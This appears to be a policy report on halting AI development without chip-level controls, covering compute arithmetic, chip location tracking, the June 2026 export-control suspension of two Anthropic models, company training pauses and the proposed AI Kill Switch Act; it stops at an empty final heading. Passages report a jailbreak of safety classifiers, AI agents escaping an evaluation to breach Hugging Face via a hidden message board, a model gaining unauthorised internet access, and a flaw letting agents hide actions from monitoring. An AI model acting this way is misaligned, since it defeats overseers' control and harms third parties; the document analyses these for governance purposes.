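# Stopping AI development without governed chips: shutdown orders, power cuts, chip seizure and inspection

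## Governed chips and what can be done without them

An AI pause is a halt or limit on the development of AI systems, which one government may impose at home or several may agree on. Most published plans for a pause work through computing hardware, because the most capable systems need very large numbers of specialised chips, and chips are easier to find and count than ideas or software. Some of these plans rely on chips that can report their location or that stop working without permission. A government that wanted a stop before such chips were in place would have to use cruder means: legal orders, power cuts, removal of equipment or on-site inspectors. How effective those would be depends on how AI systems run and what kind of stop the government wants.

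### Training, inference and the machines behind them

An AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers. A computer feeds text, code or images through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats. Developers usually follow the main training run with post-training, which teaches the raw model to follow instructions or carry out long tasks. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when a computer runs someone's question through the weights to produce an answer. The weights of even a large model fit on a few ordinary storage drives, so a copy is much easier to take out of a building than the machines that produced it.

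The AI chips in those machines, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), do the arithmetic. A server is a computer that typically holds about eight of these chips, a rack is a cabinet of servers, and a data center is a building or campus that supplies thousands of racks with electricity, cooling and network links. In a large training run the chips constantly exchange partial results, so developers put them close together and join them with very fast cables.

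The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, each of which is one FLOP. President Biden's executive order of 2023, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10^26 FLOP. The time a run takes follows from a simple division:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of the peak actually achieved)

In 2022 Nvidia, the dominant American designer of AI chips, released a generation of chips that each perform about 10^15 operations a second at peak. A well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29 days on 100,000 chips and nearly eight years on 1,000. Anyone who wants to train at this scale in a useful time therefore needs a very large site, which will have a grid connection, an owner and an address. At roughly 700 watts each, the 100,000 chips draw 70 megawatts before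 any cooling, about the average consumption of 58,000 American homes.

This is why *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats computing power as the main point at which authorities could intervene. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that advocates an international halt, but the physical argument does not depend on that position. They add that a few dozen advanced factories make the chips, so governments could monitor those too.

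The argument is weaker for inference than for training. Barnett and colleagues distinguish the capacity to restrict training from the capacities to restrict inference and post-training, and note that once a dangerous model exists, limits on training are irrelevant. Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given result, so a limit fixed in FLOP gets looser each year unless somebody lowers it.

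### What a governed chip would do

A governed chip is an AI chip with built-in features, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, that let an outside party check or limit how the owner uses the chip. Proposals differ a good deal in how much control the outside party would have.

The most modest form of chip governance is location reporting. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes the leading version, in which reference servers in several places measure how long a signal takes to reach the chip and return. Nothing travels faster than light, so a round trip of t seconds puts the chip at most 300,000 × t ÷ 2 kilometres from the server. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, cannot answer a server there in less than about 17 milliseconds. Combining measurements from several servers narrows the area. An operator can add delay to make a chip look farther away than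 it is, but cannot make it look nearer. The chip must also sign its answer with its own secret key, or another chip in the right place could reply for it.

Licensing would go further by making the chip refuse to work without a signed, unexpired permission, so an authority could stop the chip by not renewing the permission. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie and co-authors described in a 2024 interim report, is more ambitious still. It places a second, tamper-resistant processor beside the AI chip to check what the chip is doing against agreed rules. In principle, a FlexHEG could block a forbidden training run while letting a hospital's image analysis continue on the same hardware.

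Only the last two would let anyone stop a chip from a distance. Knowing a chip's location does not even show who is using it. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that some Chinese firms rent computing power from data centers abroad instead of buying Nvidia's chips. The chips they rent can be in the locations listed in their paperwork.

### Designs and mandates in late 2026

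Of these features, only location reporting had reached commercial use by December 2026. Nvidia offers it through a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which relays reporting by The Register, software on the server collects readings such as power draw, temperature and network delay. A certificate that Nvidia builds into each data-center GPU at manufacture then signs the readings, and the software sends them to Nvidia for checking. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use the tool. It said the tool covered over 100,000 data-center GPUs.

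That figure looks small compared with the smuggling that prompted the policy. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), published by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, equivalent to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Nvidia disputes the importance of such diversion. A service that operators install on declared machines will not find a chip whose owner does not install it, though a missing report may give investigators a reason to inspect.

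Stronger features are much further off. In mid-2025 Barnett and colleagues gave hardware-enabled mechanisms their lowest rating for technological readiness. Nvidia also opposes such controls. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", arguing that these would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). The objection has some force, because attackers would have a strong incentive to steal a mechanism that can disable every chip of a given model.

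The main American bill on the subject, the Chip Security Act, is narrower than its name suggests. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025 to combat smuggling, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Accounts of that version appear to conflict. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, which relays a congressional press release, reports that the bill mandates location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), which relays Bloomberg, reports that it does not require chips to have location tracking or remote disabling.

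*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), written by a self-described layperson, quotes the committee's wording of the bill. The bill would require a "chip security mechanism" that allows reliable checks on whether a chip is where it should be. Periodic audits at the customer's site would count, so a company could comply without any new hardware. The requirement would apply to chips that a company exports or transfers abroad, but not to those in American data centers. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after enactment to impose it.

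Even this much was not law at the start of December 2026. Supporters hoped to attach the bill to the annual defense act, and on 3 December Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Congress was still considering location trackers on some chips. The head of one advocacy group told the programme there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

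A licence requirement is at an earlier stage. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, plans to introduce a proposal in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify its licence before going online. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays his interview with MIT Technology Review, notes that the current bill, by contrast, would only reveal where chips are and would not switch off those that turn up in the wrong place. Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, while the industry's trade association was calling it potentially infeasible. Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

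### The chips already in place

If Congress passed Foster's proposal in 2027 and gave manufacturers one year to comply, the first licensed chips would reach customers in 2028 at the earliest, and every chip sold before then would lack the feature. Operators keep servers for several years, so chips without it would still be in use in the early 2030s. Software such as Fleet Intelligence can add reporting to some existing chips, but only if the operator cooperates, and it cannot add a tamper-resistant lock to a chip designed without one.

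These ordinary chips would make up a smaller share of the world's AI computing power as governed chips were added. Barnett and colleagues cite forecasts made in 2025 that this computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. At that rate, if every new chip were governed, ordinary chips would make up only a tenth of the total after two years. But a cluster of 100,000 ordinary chips would still pass 10^26 FLOP in about a month. And if a pause also stopped chip production, the share of ordinary chips would not shrink, because no governed chips would be added.

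### Four blunt measures

Without governed chips, governments have only blunt measures for stopping or limiting AI computing. These measures need no new chips, but they cannot finely separate permitted from forbidden use. Four of them matter most.

- A shutdown order is a legally binding instruction to a developer or data-center operator to stop a model or a facility. The recipient's own staff carry it out.
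- A power cut removes the electricity. Grid operators and governments can order curtailment, a reduction or complete cut in what a customer takes from the grid, although on-site power such as batteries and diesel generators may keep the machines going.
- Seizure takes the chips out of their owner's hands. Sealing leaves them where they are, under tamper-evident devices that show whether anyone has opened, moved or restarted the equipment.
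- On-site inspection sends people into a data center to count chips and check what the operator has declared. Inspectors can supplement their visits with off-chip monitoring, which follows a site's power, heat, network traffic or cameras from outside the chips. Inspection stops nothing by itself, but it can show whether a stop is real.

### An emergency stop and a lasting pause

"Shutting down AI" can mean two different things. One is an emergency stop, which halts a particular system or site within hours or days. Barnett and colleagues give the example of a data center running a rogue autonomous AI, or an AI that a malicious actor is using for a large cyberattack. The authorities know, or must quickly find out, which machines to stop, and they have achieved their aim once those machines are off.

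A lasting pause holds AI development below an agreed limit for months or years and lets rivals check one another's compliance. For example, *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and co-authors, proposes national rules and an international treaty to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, for two decades. The problem in such a pause is to continually assure each party that the others are not training AI in secret, since there may be no dangerous machine to switch off.

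The word "pause" can refer to either aim. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends emergency pauses that either technical staff or leaders could trigger within a project run by the US government. Such a project has one chain of command and can pause even if no one abroad can confirm it or has any reason to follow. One aim can also lead to the other. In a scenario that Barnett and colleagues call the "Last-minute Wake-up", governments act only after serious harm, first dealing with the emergency and then building a worldwide system to monitor computing. The officials building that system would have just spent their effort, and perhaps much of their goodwill, on the emergency.

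### Six tests

Six tests make it possible to compare the blunt measures with one another, and to judge each of them separately against the two aims.

- Speed is the time between a decision to act and the moment the computing actually stops. It includes the hours or weeks that lawyers, engineers and courts need, so a switch that works in a second may belong to a slow measure.
- Reach is the share of the relevant computing that a measure can affect, including chips abroad, chips nobody has declared and copies of a model on other machines. The last of these may be the hardest. Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly straightforward to shut down a system confined to data centers, but are unsure that anyone could shut down one that had spread across personal computers.
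- Selectivity is the ability to stop the forbidden activity and leave the rest alone. One data center may serve a training run, a bank and a hospital at the same time.
- Verifiability is how well an outsider can confirm that the computing has stopped and stays stopped. The outsider may be a domestic regulator with a right of entry or a rival state with good reason to suspect cheating, and evidence that satisfies the regulator may not satisfy the rival.
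- Duration is how long the stop holds before the order lapses, the owner finds a way round it or the authorities lose interest. It also covers reversibility, since a government may want to restart the machines once it judges them safe.
- Political cost covers lost business, lawsuits, harm to bystanders and quarrels with other countries, along with the lasting power that a measure hands to the state. It depends on circumstances: a cost that voters would accept during a visible attack may be too high for a precaution against a danger they cannot see.

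How much speed, reach and verifiability matter depends on the aim. In an emergency, speed matters most. A stop of a few days may be enough, and a foreign government's doubts can be addressed later. For a lasting pause, taking several weeks to start may do little harm, but if some chips aren't covered or compliance can't be fully verified, every party has a reason to suspect the others and keep its own chips running.

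## Ordering a developer to switch off: Anthropic's models in June 2026

In June 2026 a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to withdraw two of its newest models worldwide in less than five hours. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model (one of the most capable of its time).

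### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check conversations and block apparent requests for help with hacking.

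Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past such safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary about it on Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

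The two sides give different accounts of Friday 12 June. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government gave its warning without any prior communication. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government telephoned at 1 pm Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The written directive arrived at 5:21 pm, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users had lost access by about 10 pm.

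The 90-minute deadline has weaker support than the other times. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* (2026) only repeats Axios's report. Herrera and Nolan also report the deadline, but in a passage that draws on a source familiar with Anthropic. Anthropic's public statement does not mention it, and no official confirms the figure in these accounts. The evidence that officials made a demand before the letter is stronger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, has said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. If the reported times are right, the deadline passed at 2:30 pm with the models still running, and the binding letter came almost three hours later.

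Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday 16 June. Commerce first eased the restrictions on Friday 26 June, when it allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place until Tuesday 30 June, when the department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, after a little over 18 days.

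### Why a rule about foreigners affected everyone

*US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that the letter required Anthropic to get US permission before letting any foreign national, wherever located, use either model. The letter was not formally a shutdown order, because Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving Americans.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately notify one company that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, whereas export rules normally change through published regulations, often after public consultation. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

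The rule applied to people inside the United States through deemed exports. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national in the country, the law can treat the release as an export to that person's home country. Releasing the technology to a French engineer in San Francisco therefore counted as an export to France, even if she worked for Anthropic.

Anthropic had no reliable way to verify its users' nationality in real time, and many of them reached the models indirectly. Greenberg Traurig warned clients that their internal tools and automated agents might be sending requests to Fable 5 on behalf of foreign employees. The order was already in force and criminal and civil penalties were possible, so Anthropic cut off all users.

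The stop was this broad because of a gap in Anthropic's customer records. A developer that had checked its users' passports could have obeyed the same letter and kept the model running for Americans. If companies now build such checks, as Greenberg Traurig suggests they consider, a similar letter in future may stop much less.

### The disputed danger

The government feared that the jailbreak would give attackers access to hacking abilities that Fable's safeguards were meant to block. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted by Rozenshtein) and presented the export control as a reluctant last resort. The letter gave no specific details of the concern.

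Anthropic replied that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it had seen uncovered a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. When the company later tested this claim, it found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstrated. The models tested included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

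The company ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, gave some outside support. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the best case for the order, which does not depend on the government having been right about the jailbreak. If officials believe that foreigners may be gaining access to dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical questions later. This is a reasonable rule for an emergency stop if the wait is short and the evidence is properly heard afterwards. In this case, the hearing consisted of private talks between Anthropic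 and the department that had imposed the control.

Anthropic also objected to the standard, arguing that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. The administration was not seeking a general pause, though a government that was might welcome that result. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats, because they did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set.

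### The terms of return

Anthropic recovered its models partly by training a new classifier that, by its own account, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The classifier also raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

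The rest of the settlement concerned future conduct. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic separately promised designated government partners early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to test them.

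The department kept its influence over the next release after the stop ended. This could help a government that wants to act faster next time. It also means that a company's access to its own market depends on commitments it made in private talks, and no statute defines when those commitments have been met.

### Doubts about the law

The main legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology, and that under Commerce's own rules potential access is not enough. The department has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

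Commerce could respond that access to a model may leak some of its technology, because a rival can send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, a method called distillation. But the rules already deal with a similar risk in ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. Harvard Law Review sees no clear reason to treat AI models more strictly.

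The provisions Commerce cited add to the difficulty. One concerns military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. Another allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It fits better but does not settle the question about exports.

Specialists disagreed about how serious these problems were. Rozenshtein called the authority plausible, but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because existing law did not clearly cover it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

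Anthropic was open to a shutdown power, provided it followed a transparent process set out in statute. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act addresses that subject.

### What kept running

The letter named two models. Anthropic's other models remained available throughout, including Opus 4.8, which already received the requests that Fable 5 refused. Some of the same servers may have stayed in use to serve customers who switched to Opus 4.8.

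The letter did not require Anthropic to turn off any chips, give any up or report how it was using them. The licence requirement applied to exporting two models and did not limit the training of others. The company was free to start a larger training run on the night of the shutdown, and it did train the new classifier during the suspension. The weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stayed where they were, so Anthropic could restore service a day after the controls ended.

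The order may have slowed research by barring the company's foreign employees from the models. Rozenshtein warned that this could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. Commerce seems to have recognised the difficulty. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes the letter of 26 June, which exempted the foreign staff of Anthropic and of the approved partners.

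The order was thorough in achieving the government's aim of keeping foreign users away from two models, but it did almost nothing to limit AI development. It also could not restrict the other developers whose models, according to Anthropic, had the same abilities.

### What an outsider could check

Part of the shutdown was easy to confirm. Any customer could send a request to Fable 5 and see it fail, and customers in many countries could compare results. A foreign government could have run the same check with an ordinary account. The shutdown of Mythos 5 was harder to confirm, because only selected organisations had been given access.

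Customers could see that their requests failed, but they could not tell whether foreign employees had stopped using the models, whether internal copies were still running or how much computing power had moved to other work. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that export controls only work where there are physical chokepoints, with inventories that authorities can track by serial number. Models have no serial numbers, so authorities cannot track copies of them this way.

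Neither of Anthropic's statements mentions an inspection of its servers. Commerce may not have needed one, because the company had announced its compliance publicly, employed many potential whistleblowers and faced prosecution if it lied. A rival state could not have relied on any of these and would have had to take the word of both the company and its government.

### Pauses that companies chose

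Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their work without an order. Unlike the Commerce letter, these pauses affected training.

OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, had the larger problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported on 20 July that the company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. That same month, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents had coordinated through a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about, according to Fortune (2026).

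On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This form of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its largest planned run remained on hold while smaller training and evaluations continued. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* says the large run restarted on 28 August. Outsiders had little basis for judging the new precautions in August because OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the attack.

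Anthropic reported a more limited pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August. It had halted external cyber evaluations and paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks and tools in which a model trains, so a developer can suspend the riskier environments and continue training in the rest.

OpenAI went further in September, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that RL training and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which implies a start date of 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the model's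 escape to 2 September. If both reports are right, OpenAI waited more than two weeks before pausing.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet, and the company made repairs before restarting. It also barred internet access during frontier training.

Outside checking was limited. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot earlier in 2026. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. Their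 review looked for security weaknesses and did not certify that training had stopped.

OpenAI disclosed the October restart on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened. The delay may not have mattered much for the company's own repairs, but a competitor that had agreed to pause for as long as OpenAI did would have stayed paused during those weeks while OpenAI trained.

A developer can act very quickly when it doesn't have to wait for a government. OpenAI describes a system that monitors its agents and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule out a real violation within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. This is the company's own account of its target, and the system works only for behaviour that the monitoring catches, whereas the Hugging Face agents'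 message board had gone unnoticed.

### A willing company under its own government

The June episode is good evidence that a government can quickly stop public access to a model that a domestic company runs on servers it controls. The shutdown came about a day after Amazon's warning and less than five hours after the letter to Anthropic, and it required neither new chips nor a power cut.

However, Anthropic did not withdraw the models when officials asked, and acted only once it had a legal directive. President Trump praised the speed of the response in an interview with Axios (2026), adding that "people get put in prison immediately for that". An open fight with its regulator would also have been very expensive for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. It had filed to do so only weeks earlier, at a valuation above $900 billion (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's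 Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

A less willing company could have gone to court immediately, using the arguments about exports. Anthropic itself had recently shown that this can work. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* reports that a federal judge blocked the administration's earlier attempt to cut the company off from government business, although the government appealed. A company could also announce compliance and secretly keep a model running internally. We can learn little from the June case about how quickly officials would detect that or what they would do next, because they never had to deal with it.

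We can learn even less from the order about other countries. Commerce had power over Anthropic because the company's offices, executives and investors were subject to American law. A letter to a Chinese developer would not have had that force, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are already public. The order may even have made international cooperation harder, because it cut off allies along with adversaries. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to do this a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

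In the United States, the effect spread to OpenAI without a further letter. At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime". That may make a second emergency stop easier, as long as the companies still believe refusing would be worse for them than complying.

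## The AI Kill Switch Act and the politics of a shutdown power

Six weeks after the Commerce Department used export law to take two Anthropic models offline, two members of Congress proposed a shutdown power designed for AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July 2026. The bill would require large AI companies to keep the technical means to stop their own systems. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to use those means after certain kinds of incident. The name is a little misleading, because the company's own staff would have to carry out the order. Officials would get no button and no direct access to developers' servers, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu.

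### Which systems and companies it covers

A system counts as "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If an AI chip of the 2022 generation rents for $2 an hour and achieves 40% of its peak speed, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a little below the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. If the rent halved, the same money would buy twice as many operations, so the limit would loosen as computing got cheaper, even if algorithms didn't improve.

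The company must operate such a system, offer it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and have earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. A laboratory that trained an enormous model but sold nothing would not qualify. The bill also exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

The revenue condition is ambiguous because "such technology" could mean all of a company's large AI systems or one particular system. OpenAI and Anthropic easily qualify under the first reading. Under the second, a new model cannot qualify until the year after its release. Claude Fable 5, for example, launched in June 2026 and had no revenue in 2025. By the time a model qualifies, its developer may have replaced it.

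The Secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could fix this. The bill requires updated definitions of covered companies and covered technology within 90 days of enactment and every year thereafter. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the agency would also decide which security incidents count, but the bill gives it no such power because Congress would define an incident in the statute.

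### What would trigger an order

The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Four kinds of event count, unless they happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws.

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system acts in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
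- The system conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario and gives examples, such as a system changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the second of these requires any harm, so officials could act in an emergency without waiting for casualties. But the wording also covers quite small events. For example, a coding agent that hides a failed test from the software supervising it has concealed an action from a monitoring mechanism. The main protection against overreaction is that the ordered action must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.

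Companies would have 15 days after learning of an incident to report it, which is very slow for an emergency stop. Officials might hear of a serious incident sooner from victims or the press, as they heard of the Fable jailbreak from Amazon, but they could not count on it. Moran has separately proposed an AI Incident Reporting Act with a seven-day deadline, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Reports under that bill would go to the Commerce Department, so a company might have to report the same event to two departments on different schedules.

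### From order to inspection

Every covered company would have to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. With these measures, an order could be much more selective than the June directive was, but the final rules could omit them.

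Before issuing an order, the Secretary would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The text sets no time limit for those talks and no deadline for the stop. Once the order arrived, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable". Keeping the weights would let investigators study the failure and let the company restart the model later, but someone would have to guard them because a dangerous model would still exist.

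Officials would have to verify the company's confirmation through audits, operating data, on-site inspection or other forensic work. This would improve on the June shutdown, when outsiders could see that their requests failed but not what was running inside Anthropic. It would help a foreign government less, because the bill keeps companies' nonpublic submissions secret. The required report to Congress covers the incident and the order but need not include what the inspectors found.

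A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The order would stay in force during the review, and the request would fail automatically if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of its issue. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions for lifting them, so a company could end up negotiating its return in private, much as Anthropic did.

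Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, in both cases after notice and a chance for a hearing. A year of the higher fine would total $7.3 billion, enough to ruin a company near the $500 million threshold, but a company with tens of billions in revenue could pay the daily fine for weeks while it fought the order. The government could also sue for an injunction. Unlike export law, the bill has no criminal penalties.

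An exception for technical defects could weaken the whole scheme. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovery. A kill switch is most likely to fail because of a technical defect that nobody notices until the switch is needed. On a plain reading, a company whose switch failed in a crisis could escape a fine by repairing it within 30 days.

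### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

The July attack on Hugging Face is an obvious test of the bill. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) summarises OpenAI's 21 July disclosure. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model found and combined weaknesses in OpenAI's research environment and Hugging Face's systems. They went beyond the scope of the exercise and reached test solutions stored in Hugging Face's production database. The press release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to the attack and to the trouble over Anthropic's models.

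The first difficulty is that the bill may not cover an unreleased model. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that covered systems are those offered to third parties, and OpenAI had not offered this one to anybody. The bill's wording is open to argument, though, because it defines covered technology only by the cost of the computing and puts the conditions about customers and revenue in its definition of a covered company. An expensive unreleased model could therefore be covered if OpenAI qualifies through its other products, but not if each model has to meet the conditions separately.

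The exclusion for testing is harder to overcome. Anadolu concludes that the breach would not necessarily have activated the law, because it happened during an evaluation. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left when they entered another company's servers. That is a strong reply on red-teaming, but the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define. OpenAI could say that the agents were still working on the test it had given them.

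The models' goal also makes the bill harder to apply, because its loss-of-control test depends partly on whether the developer intended that goal. OpenAI had told the models to pursue advanced exploitation, and they did so by means it had not approved. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute describes the event in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) as "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it". Breaking out of a test environment might still count as altering safety restrictions without permission, but OpenAI would have a respectable defence.

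The poor fit may have arisen because the sponsors apparently drafted the testing exclusion before they knew about the case. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The date also weakens the complaint, which Reason reports, that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident.

Congress could exclude tests in which the model stays contained and cover any in which it escapes. The distinction matters for an emergency power because developers often test their most capable models for dangerous abilities before giving outsiders access. As drafted, the bill gives officials the clearest authority over models already on sale.

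The Act may not cover the Anthropic case either. Amazon's researchers had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which does not clearly fit any of the four kinds of incident, and their work looks a lot like structured testing. Even if the Act had been in force, a Secretary who shared Commerce's fears in June might have had to use export law.

### A pause without an incident

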